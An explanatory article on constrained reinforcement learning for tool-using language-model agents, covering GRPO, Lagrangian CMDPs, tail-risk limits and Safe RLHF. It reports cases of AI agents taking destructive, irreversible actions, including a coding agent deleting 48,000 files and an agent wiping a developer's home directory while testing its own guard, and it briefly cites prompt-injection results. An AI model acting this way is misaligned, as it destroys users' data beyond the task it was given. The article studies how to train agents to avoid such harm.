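# Constrained reinforcement learning for tool-using language-model agents

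## How tool-using agents are trained, and where safety enters

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a program or a judge grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour with good grades becomes more frequent. If one grade covers both usefulness and harm, enough usefulness can outweigh the harm. Constrained reinforcement learning methods therefore score the two separately, with a reward for doing the task and a cost for damage along the way, and search for the highest reward among behaviours whose cost stays under a limit. Researchers now apply these methods to language models, including models that operate software as well as write.

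### Agents and tool calls

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It becomes a tool-using agent when the software around it runs some of that text as commands and feeds the results back to the model as input. The tools can be anything a program can access, such as a file system or an email account.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement formally. At each step the agent receives an observation, which contains the user's request, the history so far and any tool outputs. The agent then calls a tool, refuses, or gives a final answer. A tool call produces the next observation. The attempt ends when the agent refuses, answers, or reaches the turn limit. The complete record of one attempt is called a trajectory, or rollout. The model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability.

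*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harmful tool call takes effect as soon as it runs and often can't be undone. Harmful text, by contrast, does no damage until someone reads it and acts on it. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A filter on the agent's final message comes too late to prevent this kind of harm. Agarwal and colleagues make the same criticism of alignment methods built for chat, which supervise the final response but not the steps before it.

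All of this can happen when the user is not malicious and the request is ordinary. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost about 700 GB of data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He had asked Anthropic's Claude for a script to clear out the temporary files that AI agents kept leaving behind. According to Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, a safety review found a link in the temporary folder that could lead the script into other parts of the disk, so the agent wrote a guarded deletion tool. It then tested the guard by trying to delete Guillemot's home directory. The guard failed and the home directory was deleted, while the temporary files remained. This is one developer's account, and it doesn't show what in the model's training led to the behaviour.

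In a simpler version of that chore, a user asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent can delete the largest folders directly, check first by listing what the folders contain or asking the user, or decline. Ruan and colleagues used a request like this in ToolEmu, a test bed in which a language model simulates the tools. The *ToolEmu poster* shows an agent responding with a command to delete everything on the machine.

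The choice is hard because the agent can't tell from the request whether the folders hold junk or somebody's only copy of something. Dong and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeTask, around this problem. It has 1,295 simulated office and engineering jobs, all with benign requests, and a hidden hazard in 12.4% of episodes on average. Acting directly almost always takes two tool calls, while the careful route takes a median of seven when there is no hazard. Before any reinforcement learning, three open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of the hazardous episodes.

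Some of that may come from the wording, since every request to two of the three models ended with an instruction to "do it with as few tool calls as possible". But the third model, OLMo-3-7B, was not given that instruction and still caused harm in about 85% of its hazardous episodes.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning changes how often the agent takes each of these routes. One round of it goes like this:

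1. The current policy attempts the same request several times. The model draws its tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. One deletes at once, another lists the files first.
2. A program or a judge gives each trajectory a reward. On SafeTask a program computes it from the state of the simulated environment. Agarwal and colleagues have a second language model compare the trajectories in pairs, and the number of comparisons a trajectory wins (a tie counts half) becomes the main part of its reward.
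3. The algorithm converts rewards into advantages. An advantage is how much better a trajectory or an action scored than expected.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted policy.

The adjustment in the last step follows a policy gradient. For each sampled action the update contains the term

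∇θ log πθ(a | s) · A

and the algorithm averages these terms over the batch. Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives to action a in situation s, and A is the advantage. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The advantage sets how strongly to push, and a negative advantage reverses the push.

Taking many steps on one batch of rollouts reduces the number that must be collected, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that this often leads to destructively large updates. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) addresses this by dividing the probability of each action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and removing the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old policy gave the first token of a file-listing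 command a probability of 0.10, and that token earned a positive advantage. With this band, PPO gives no incentive to raise the token's probability above 0.12 until the next batch.

This clipping led to much better results when Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the objective averaged 0.82 with clipping at that width and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty.

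PPO also compares each action with an expected score, which comes from a critic (or value model), a second network that learns to predict the score still to come from any point in a trajectory. A good critic can lower its prediction right after a bad tool call, so PPO can in principle attribute a low score to that step. But *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that a language model's critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that it is hard to train the critic to predict well at every token because the score usually arrives only at the last one.

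### Comparing rollouts with each other

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a method without a critic, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. For rollout i with reward R_i,

A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. *SmartSnap* (2025) writes the formula in this form for whole agent trajectories. The subtraction and division together are group normalization. The clipping carries over from PPO.

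*DeepSeekMath* tested GRPO on mathematics questions, where it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the competition benchmark MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. Agarwal and colleagues apply GRPO to agents with tools, as do Dong and colleagues. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts per question, Dong and colleagues used 32 per request, and Agarwal and colleagues used groups of four.

Here is a group of four for the disk-space request, with invented rewards. The reward counts the space freed and subtracts a small penalty for extra tool calls.

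| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted directly; the folder held junk | 1.0 | +0.73 |
| 2 | Deleted directly; the folder held the user's only copy of some photos | 1.0 | +0.73 |
| 3 | Checked first, then deleted only junk | 0.8 | +0.24 |
| 4 | Declined | 0.0 | −1.70 |

The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so rollout 1 gets (1.0 − 0.7) / 0.41, or about 0.73. (Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which shrinks all four advantages by 13%.) Rollout 2 destroyed something the user cared about, yet the update reinforces it exactly as much as rollout 1 and three times as strongly as the careful rollout 3. The update is working as designed, because the reward measures only freed space and tool calls, and rollout 2 scored perfectly on both.

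GRPO also cannot assign credit within an episode, as *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) points out. Dong and colleagues give every token that the agent wrote in an episode the same advantage, and mask out the tokens that the tools returned, since the policy did not produce them. If the agent in rollout 2 had first run a harmless command to measure disk usage, that command would get the same advantage as the fatal deletion.

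When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the update, because every R_i equals the mean. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question on which all eight attempts fail, so the computation spent on them yields no update.

Rare hazards pose a related problem because a harm can appear in a group only if at least one of its rollouts includes the hazard. If each episode independently has a 10% chance of including the hazard, a group of four rollouts will have none that do about 66% of the time, and a group of 32 about 3% of the time. On two of their three benchmarks, Dong and colleagues raise the hazard's frequency to 40% during training so that every group contains enough hazardous episodes, then reweight the rollouts so that the objective still reflects a rate of 10%.

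Many training recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities drift from the starting model's, though Dong and colleagues train without one.

### Three ways to bring in safety

The lost photos can affect training only if something detects the loss. The judge that sets the reward can do this, as when Agarwal and colleagues ask a language model which of two trajectories is safer and more appropriate. If the trainer instead measures harm separately, as a cost, it needs a rule for combining the cost with the reward.

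An additive penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of cost. SafeTask applies this kind of penalty to items that the agent has corrupted. With its median harm cost of 0.7 for one full unit of harm, rollout 2 would score 0.3 instead of 1.

A veto withholds the task reward, or replaces it with a fixed bad score, whenever a trajectory breaks a limit. SafeTask applies a veto to irreversible catastrophes, so rollout 2 would score −0.7 no matter how much space it had freed.

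A constraint with an adaptive penalty starts from a limit, such as harm in no more than one trajectory in a hundred. The algorithm then adjusts the penalty for harm, raising it while the measured rate is above the limit and lowering it when the rate is below. Dong and colleagues train a baseline of this type called Lagrangian GRPO.

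## Writing the safety requirement as a constraint

A requirement such as "harm in no more than one trajectory in a hundred" must be stated precisely before an algorithm can train an agent to meet it. The standard way to do this is with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with a threshold that its average must not exceed.

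### States, actions and costs for an agent with tools

For the agent with a disk to clear, an action is a refusal, a final answer, or a tool call with all its arguments. The state should contain everything that affects what happens next, including the contents of each folder. The agent can't see those contents, so *AgentBoundary* (2026) models a tool-using agent as a partially observed process, in which the agent receives only an observation of the environment's state.

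The usual way to recover a Markov decision process is to treat the whole history so far as the state. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does this for agents that pay for each tool call out of a fixed budget. Under this definition, two disks with different contents count as the same state until some tool output differs, and the risk of deleting a folder is an average over all the disks that fit the history. Listing the folder first splits that state into several, and deleting the folder is safe in only some of them.

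Each action in a state earns a reward r(s, a) and incurs costs c_k(s, a), where k numbers the kinds of harm (lost files might be one, leaked data another). Adding these up along a trajectory and averaging over the policy's trajectories gives the expected reward J_R(π) and the expected costs J_k(π). The problem, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state it, is to

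maximize J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k.

A policy that meets every threshold d_k is feasible.

Many versions also multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This suits irreversible harm poorly, because with γ = 0.99 a deletion at step 50 counts only about 0.6 times as much as the same deletion at the start. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses fixed-length episodes without discounting, which suits an agent with a turn limit.

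The trainer also has to decide what counts as harm. *AgentBoundary* uses two yes/no indicators, one for completing the authorized task and one for a forbidden side effect, and the second is 1 even if the agent only proposes the side effect. A deletion command that a sandbox blocks would therefore still cost 1. (Where no program can compute the cost, a learned cost model can estimate it.)

### Turning the limit into a price

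The Lagrangian combines the reward and the limits in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ_k λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k), with every λ_k ≥ 0.

Each multiplier λ_k is a price per unit of cost above the threshold. The constrained problem is the same as the max-min problem

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ].

If a policy breaks limit k, the kth bracket is positive, so raising λ_k lowers L without bound and the inner minimum is minus infinity. If a policy is feasible, no bracket is positive, so the inner minimum is J_R(π), reached by setting every λ_k to zero. The outer maximization therefore picks the feasible policy with the highest reward.

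Reversing the order gives the dual problem, which is to find the policy that maximizes L for each λ, then choose the λ that minimizes that maximum. This order is more practical because, with λ fixed, the terms λ_k d_k don't depend on the policy, which leaves ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r − Σ λ_k c_k. The subtracted sum is an additive penalty, so solving the dual problem amounts to searching for the right size of penalty.

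The dual value can't be lower than the constrained optimum because, for any penalty, the best feasible policy has an L at least as large as its reward. It can be higher, and the difference is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, some penalty makes the maximum of L equal to the constrained optimum.

### The disk-space request worked through

Here is the disk-space request again, with new invented numbers. The reward is the average usefulness of each route, and the cost is the probability that it destroys something the user needed. The last four columns give the penalized score, which is the reward minus λ times the cost.

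| Route | Reward | Cost | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.11 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete directly | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 | −9.00 |
| Check first | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Decline | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Let the threshold be d = 0.05. Always deleting directly exceeds it, with an expected cost of 0.10, while always checking first stays 0.04 below it. An agent that deletes directly with probability p and otherwise checks first has an expected cost of 0.10p + 0.01(1 − p). Its expected reward rises with p, so the best p is the one that brings the expected cost to exactly 0.05, which is 0.04 / 0.09, or about 44%. The expected reward is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.444, or about 0.944.

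Deleting and checking score the same when 1 − 0.10λ = 0.9 − 0.01λ, which gives λ ≈ 1.11. With a fixed penalty below that value, the best policy is to always delete. Between 1.11 and 90 it is to always check, and above 90 it is to decline. When deleting and checking tie, every mixture of them scores the same, so the penalty doesn't favor the 44% mixture over any other.

The duality gap is still zero. At λ = 1.11 the best penalized score is 0.889, and adding back λd = 0.056 gives 0.944, which equals the constrained optimum. Solving the dual problem gives the optimal value and multiplier but does not identify the optimal policy.

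Without randomization, the agent would have to choose one route and stick to it. Its best feasible choice would be always checking, with a value of 0.9, while the dual value would stay at 0.944, leaving a gap of 0.044. Roy and colleagues, following Altman, note that deterministic policies are enough for ordinary Markov decision processes but in general not for constrained ones.

The same calculation at other thresholds gives the whole trade-off:

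| Threshold d | Best policy | Reward | Optimal price λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Always delete directly | 1.000 | 0 to 1.11 |
| 0.05 | Delete directly 44%, check 56% | 0.944 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | Always check | 0.900 | 1.11 to 90 |
| 0.005 | Check 50%, decline 50% | 0.450 | 90 |

The Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which reward increases as the harm limit loosens. Between thresholds of 0.01 and 0.10, each extra 0.01 of allowed harm adds only 0.011 of reward. Below 0.01, the rate is 0.9 of reward per 0.01 of allowed harm, because the agent has to give up whole tasks to get any safer.

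### When the duality gap is zero

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if policies may randomize, rewards and costs are bounded, and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition).

Their proof uses the frequencies with which a policy visits each state-action pair. Any weighted average of two policies' visit frequencies is itself the visit frequency of some policy, so the curve of best achievable reward against the threshold never gets steeper as the threshold loosens. In the example, its slope falls from 90 to 1.11 and then to 0. At any chosen threshold, a straight line can therefore touch the curve so that the whole curve lies on or below it. The slope of that line is the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

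Slater's condition is easy to satisfy for an agent that can always decline, since refusing everything normally causes no harm and so meets any threshold above zero. The condition can fail if the trainer sets d = 0 or adds a second limit on how often the agent may refuse.

The condition also bounds the optimal multiplier. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the multiplier is at most the reward a strictly feasible policy gives up relative to the optimum, divided by that policy's margin below the limit. At d = 0.05, always declining gives a bound of 0.944 / 0.05, or about 19. Always checking gives 0.044 / 0.04, or 1.11, which is the multiplier's exact value.

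The zero-gap result applies to a single known environment. If the limit must hold for every environment in some range, for example because nobody knows how common hazards will be once the agent is in use, the gap can be positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows this with a small counterexample.

### What changes for a neural network trained by gradient steps

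The theorem covers all randomized policies, but a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting shortfall is small if the network can approximate any policy closely. The shortfall grows in proportion to the approximation error and with the size of the optimal multipliers. They caution that many policy networks for robots output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't represent arbitrary randomization. A language model is less limited because it outputs a probability for every possible next token.

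Their convergence result also assumes that, for each λ, training comes close to the best penalized policy. They tested this on a small grid where a simulated agent can reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved each penalized problem exactly, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy gradient step per update of λ, the gap shrank more slowly and settled only near zero, although the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. With a very coarse policy, the agent learned no successful route. Nobody can solve the penalized problem exactly for a language model, so the single-step case is the relevant one, and gradient training on a large network is not guaranteed to end near the best policy.

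Even with perfect optimization, the Lagrangian approach may not find the optimal policy, because other policies can tie with it. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal policy is always among those that score best at the optimal Lagrange multiplier, but other policies, including infeasible ones, can score equally well. In the disk example, always deleting and the 44% mixture tie in this way. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) therefore claim too much when they write, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, that the approach is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy with infinite data because the duality gap is zero.

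Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much time as possible in a third place. The agent can solve the task by choosing between the available moves with a coin flip, but no fixed reward weights on the three places single out that policy. If the weights are all equal, every policy scores the same, and otherwise the agent goes to a favoured place.

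Training with an adaptive Lagrange multiplier then oscillated. The multiplier rose until the policy switched to staying in the neglected place, then fell until the policy switched back. The policies met the requirement when averaged over time, but no single policy did. In the plotted run, the network also lagged, changing its behaviour roughly 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier crossed the switching point.

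The disk-space agent could behave the same way. It might delete without looking in 44% of its training episodes and still end on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that always does so. One remedy is to draw at random from policies saved during training, as Liu and colleagues do when they build each episode's policy from several iterations. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of those policies is not equivalent. Storing all the policies is impractical, and for the disk-space agent, drawing at random would also mean knowingly sending 44% of requests to a checkpoint that deletes without looking.

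### When a fixed penalty does the same job

At a threshold of 0.01, the constrained optimum is always to check. Any penalty strictly between 1.11 and 90 makes this the only best policy, so a trainer who guessed 5 or 50 would get the same result as with the constraint. A constraint and a penalty are interchangeable in this sense whenever only one policy is best at the chosen penalty. They are not interchangeable at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.005, where the constrained optimum is a mixture of policies.

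Two features of language-model training make the difference smaller than it is in the example. The first is the KL penalty for diverging from the starting model, which leaves exactly one best policy for each value of λ. Suppose the starting model picks the three routes equally often and the KL penalty has weight 0.1. A fixed λ of about 1.36 then gives the 44% mixture, though the trainer would still have to find that value.

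The second is the variety of requests. Some folders are obviously caches and others might hold photographs, so the extra risk of deleting without checking differs from request to request. With a fixed penalty λ, the agent checks whenever λ times that extra risk exceeds the reward lost by checking. As λ rises, the agent checks on more requests, and the average cost falls in small steps instead of one large jump. If requests vary enough, some fixed penalty brings the average cost close to any given threshold, and the agent hardly needs to randomize.

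A fixed penalty and a limit also have different effects when the environment changes. Suppose hazards become six times as common, raising the harm rate to 0.60 for direct deletion and 0.06 for checking first. With a fixed penalty of 2, the agent still checks every time, so its harm rate exceeds the limit of 0.05. A constrained agent retrained under these conditions would decline about 17% of requests to stay within the limit, and its penalty would have to rise to 15.

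Finding good penalties by trial and error gets harder with each added requirement. Roy and colleagues trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes per requirement. With the marker requirement alone, every penalty size produced a policy that met it, and many of these policies navigated well. With two requirements, only 2 of 49 combinations produced a policy that met both and navigated well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

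### How harmless runs offset harmful ones

The optimal policy at d = 0.05 is an odd one to want from an agent. The agent could check every time and stay far below the limit, but it deletes some folders without checking, using up the rest of the allowance to gain an extra 0.044 of reward. If the agent had no way to check, the optimal policy would be to delete directly half the time and decline the other half. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) make this criticism of CMDPs in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, noting that an average limit allows optimal policies that mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent over-cautious behaviour.

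Averaging over different requests has the same effect. On SafeTask, where 12.4% of episodes are hazardous, an agent that caused harm in 40% of the hazardous episodes would have an overall harm rate just under 5%. It would pass a 5% limit because most episodes give it no chance to do damage. A trainer who knows which episodes are hazardous can set a separate limit for them, so that the threshold no longer depends on how many harmless episodes the training set includes.

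Offsetting can also happen during training. Zhou and colleagues distinguish soft violation, in which amounts below the limit offset amounts above it across successive policies, from hard violation, which adds up only the amounts above. A run that alternates between always deleting and always declining has an average cost of exactly 0.05, so after every pair of policies its soft violation returns to zero, while its hard violation grows by 0.05. But hard violation still uses each policy's expected cost, so the 44% mixture has no hard violation even though it sometimes destroys files.

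*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small example to show the difference between limiting total damage in every episode and limiting its average. One action earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and the other ends the episode. If total damage may never exceed five, the best policy takes the harmful action five times and then ends the episode. If only the average must stay at or below five, that policy is still optimal, but so is one that takes the harmful action with probability 5/6 at every step. The second policy's damage also averages five, but it reaches ten or more in about 16% of episodes.

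### Limiting probability, the tail or every step

A trainer can limit something other than the average. Consider two invented agents, where cost is the number of files lost:

| Agent | Average files lost | Runs with any loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: loses 1 file in 5% of runs | 0.05 | 5% | 1 |
| B: loses 50 files in 0.1% of runs | 0.05 | 0.1% | 5 |

A limit on the average loss does not distinguish A from B. Only B meets a limit of 1% on the share of runs with any loss, and only A meets a limit of two files on the average loss in the worst 1% of runs.

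*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls the limit on the share of runs a joint chance constraint. This constraint requires the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode to stay below a threshold. The survey describes it as hard to optimize directly. Some methods instead limit the expected number of violations, which is never less than the probability of at least one violation. An average of at most 0.01 lost files per run therefore guarantees a loss in at most 1% of runs. The converse does not hold, since agent B loses files in only 0.1% of runs but averages 0.05 lost files per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that a suitable average limit can imply a probability limit without being equivalent to it. The two limits become identical if the cost is 1 for a trajectory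 with any violations and 0 otherwise.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share of trajectories, as in the last column of the table. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* for limits of this type in tool-using agents, where most runs do almost no harm and a few do a great deal. Their version gives more weight to worse outcomes within the tail. They apply it while the agent is running, not during training, by comparing the estimated tail risk of the next step with what remains of a budget for the whole task. On a Llama3-70B agent, this cut the success rate of one class of prompt-injection attacks, which slip instructions into the agent's input, from 87.75% to 43.5%. The baseline was an undefended agent, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from using the tail instead of the average.

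Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared cost limits on a simulated car. A version that limited the average cost ended with a mean just below the budget, but individual episodes often exceeded the budget, sometimes more than doubling it. A version that limited only the expected amount above the budget brought that amount close to zero and lost relatively little reward. Tail limits add less when each run's cost is either 0 or 1. If 1% of runs have a cost of 1 and the rest 0, the worst 5% average 0.2, so a limit on that average is equivalent to a limit on the violation rate.

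The strictest option requires every trajectory to stay within the limit with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) describes this as much stronger than limits on the average or on CVaR. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) uses a trajectory-level limit to shorten the reasoning of language models, granting the reward only if the whole episode stays within its cost budget. This rule suits a token budget because the model controls how much it writes. In the disk example, the model doesn't control what is in a folder, and even checking has a 1% chance of harm, so the only policy that never does harm is to decline every request.

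Limits can also apply to each step, but per-step limits miss harm that builds up. An agent could delete a backup, which loses nothing yet, and later overwrite the original. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call a state unrecoverable if no sequence of later actions can prevent a violation, and they want the agent to avoid such states as well as immediate harm. An agent could try to do this by tracking how much of the cost budget remains and taking only actions whose expected future cost fits within it. The paper shows that tracking the exact remainder works when outcomes are certain but not when they are random. With a budget of 0.05, checking seems to fit because its expected cost is 0.01, but its actual cost is either 0 or 1, and a cost of 1 is twenty times the budget.

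A safety limit that applies on average can be useful, but it can't guarantee that a particular tool call is safe. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that constrained training reduces how often an agent proposes unsafe actions, but that run-time protection is still necessary.

### Choosing a threshold that means something

If the cost is an arbitrary score, a designer can't tell whether a threshold of 25 is strict or lax. Roy and colleagues cite earlier robotics work in which researchers had to train without any constraint to learn the normal range of costs before they could pick thresholds. Roy and colleagues avoid this step by making every cost an indicator that is 1 when a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the rate at which the behaviour occurs, so the designer can choose a threshold between 0 and 1 in advance. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it,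 the designer swaps the 0 and the 1. For example, requiring an agent to look at a marker at least 90% of the time becomes a limit of 10% on the time it spends not looking.

Their rate is a share of steps, which works for a game character in constant motion. For a tool-using agent, a share of trajectories is usually better. If 1% of tool calls are harmful and every trajectory has seven calls, up to 7% of trajectories can involve harm. An agent could also lower its rate per call without doing less damage, by adding harmless calls. For example, one bad deletion is half the calls in a two-call trajectory but only 1% of the calls in a hundred-call trajectory.

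Yes/no costs ignore severity, so losing one temporary file counts the same as losing 48,000 files. At 10,000 jobs a day, a 1% limit allows 100 harmful jobs a day, which might be acceptable if they misplace temporary files but not if they delete home directories. Since a CMDP can have several costs, the trainer can add a second yes/no cost for irrecoverable loss, with a much lower limit.

The choice of threshold should also reflect the trade-off between safety and usefulness. In the disk example, 0.01 is a natural threshold because tightening it to 0.005 halves the reward, while loosening it to 0.05 allows five times as much harm for about 5% more reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a single policy that takes the budget as an input, so they could plot reward against budget without retraining and see where loosening the limit further added little reward.

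Policies are also harder to learn under tight limits. For problems small enough to list every state, Liu and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy with no violation grows with the inverse square of the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. If declining has zero safety cost, that margin equals the threshold, so lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies their bound by 100. Their algorithm trains against a threshold slightly below the real one to ensure that the policy meets the limit despite estimation error.

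## Learning usefulness and harm separately: Safe RLHF

A program can check whether a file still exists, but it can't reliably decide whether a chatbot's answer is insulting or dangerous. For harms like these, the trainer has to learn the cost from human judgements. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to do this and to use the learned cost as a constraint. The paper describes its method as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

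In ordinary RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and PPO then trains the language model to write responses that get a high predicted score. "Better" has to cover both usefulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to pick a lock is harmless, but it doesn't help someone locked out of their own house. Safe RLHF collects separate human judgments of the two qualities and combines them only in the policy update.

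### Two sets of labels

Crowdworkers first mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to financial crime. The workers then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B answers more fully and is better organized. B ranks higher for helpfulness, A ranks higher for harmlessness, and only A counts as safe.

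Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels somewhat more consistent. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. When the researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Two workers still disagreed on about a third of the comparisons when the questions were separate, which limits how accurate any model trained on these labels can be.

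When the researchers ran ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences, the model became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. The two methods used different labels and different training objectives, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the labels.

### The reward model and the cost model

Both models start from LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For a prompt x, let y_w be the response that workers found more helpful and y_l the other one. The reward model R minimizes

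−log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The quantity inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that a person prefers y_w. If y_w scores 2 points higher than y_l, that probability is 88%.

Only the difference between the scores matters here, so adding 3 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. This is harmless for a reward, which training only tries to raise. A cost has to be compared with a limit, and a limit is meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The cost model's loss therefore has two extra terms, which use the safe/unsafe labels. Let y_w now be the more harmful response of the pair, and let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The cost model C minimizes

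−log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(x, y_l)).

The extra terms fix the position of zero. Suppose y_w is harmful with a cost of 2 and y_l is harmless with a cost of −1. The three terms are about 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term at 0.05, but the harmless response now has a cost of 2, on the wrong side of zero, so its term rises to 2.13 and the total to 2.18.

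Taken on their own, the extra terms also make σ(C) the predicted probability that a worker would label the response harmful, which is 50% at C = 0. Dai and colleagues describe these terms as a comparison between each response and an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary and has zero cost.

The comparisons still matter because they distinguish mildly harmful responses from very harmful ones. When the researchers used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less effectively.

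On test data, the first cost model ranked 74% of pairs the way the workers had and gave 96% of responses a cost with the correct sign. That share fell to about 85% in the two later rounds of training, which added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

### From every response to the average

The original goal was a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. A language model that samples freely gives every possible response some probability, however small, so it can't meet this requirement exactly. Dai and colleagues say only that such a guarantee is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, and they replace it with a limit on the average:

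maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d.

This is the constrained problem of the previous section, with one response as the whole trajectory. The threshold d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. (The paper writes the threshold as −d, so its signs are reversed.)

### One training step

The policy writes a response of up to 512 tokens, and the reward and cost models score the finished text. PPO converts the two scores into two advantages for each token, A_R for reward and A_C for cost. Leaving out the clipping, the update then uses the combined advantage

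(A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost, 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), add up to 1. When λ rises from 1 to 10, the weight on cost rises from 0.50 to 0.91 and the weight on reward falls from 0.50 to 0.09. Without the division, the same change in λ would multiply the cost part of the update by ten.

The division also explains why, in the paper's appendix, half of the KL penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost. If the full penalty has weight β, its weight in the combined objective is (β/2 + λβ/2) / (1 + λ), which is β/2 for any λ. The weight on reward shrinks as λ rises, so a large λ makes usefulness count for less relative to both safety and staying close to the starting model.

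The multiplier then changes according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (C̄ − d),

where α is a learning rate and C̄ is a moving average of recent costs. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive.

This example update uses the settings of the third round (λ = 1, α = 0.04 and d = −3) and an invented average cost of 2. The average is 5 above the limit d, so ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, and λ rises from 1 to 1.22. The table shows the effect on two responses, whose advantages are also invented.

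| Response | A_R | A_C | Combined at λ = 1 | Combined at λ = 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but harmful answer | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| Refusal | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.25 | +0.37 |

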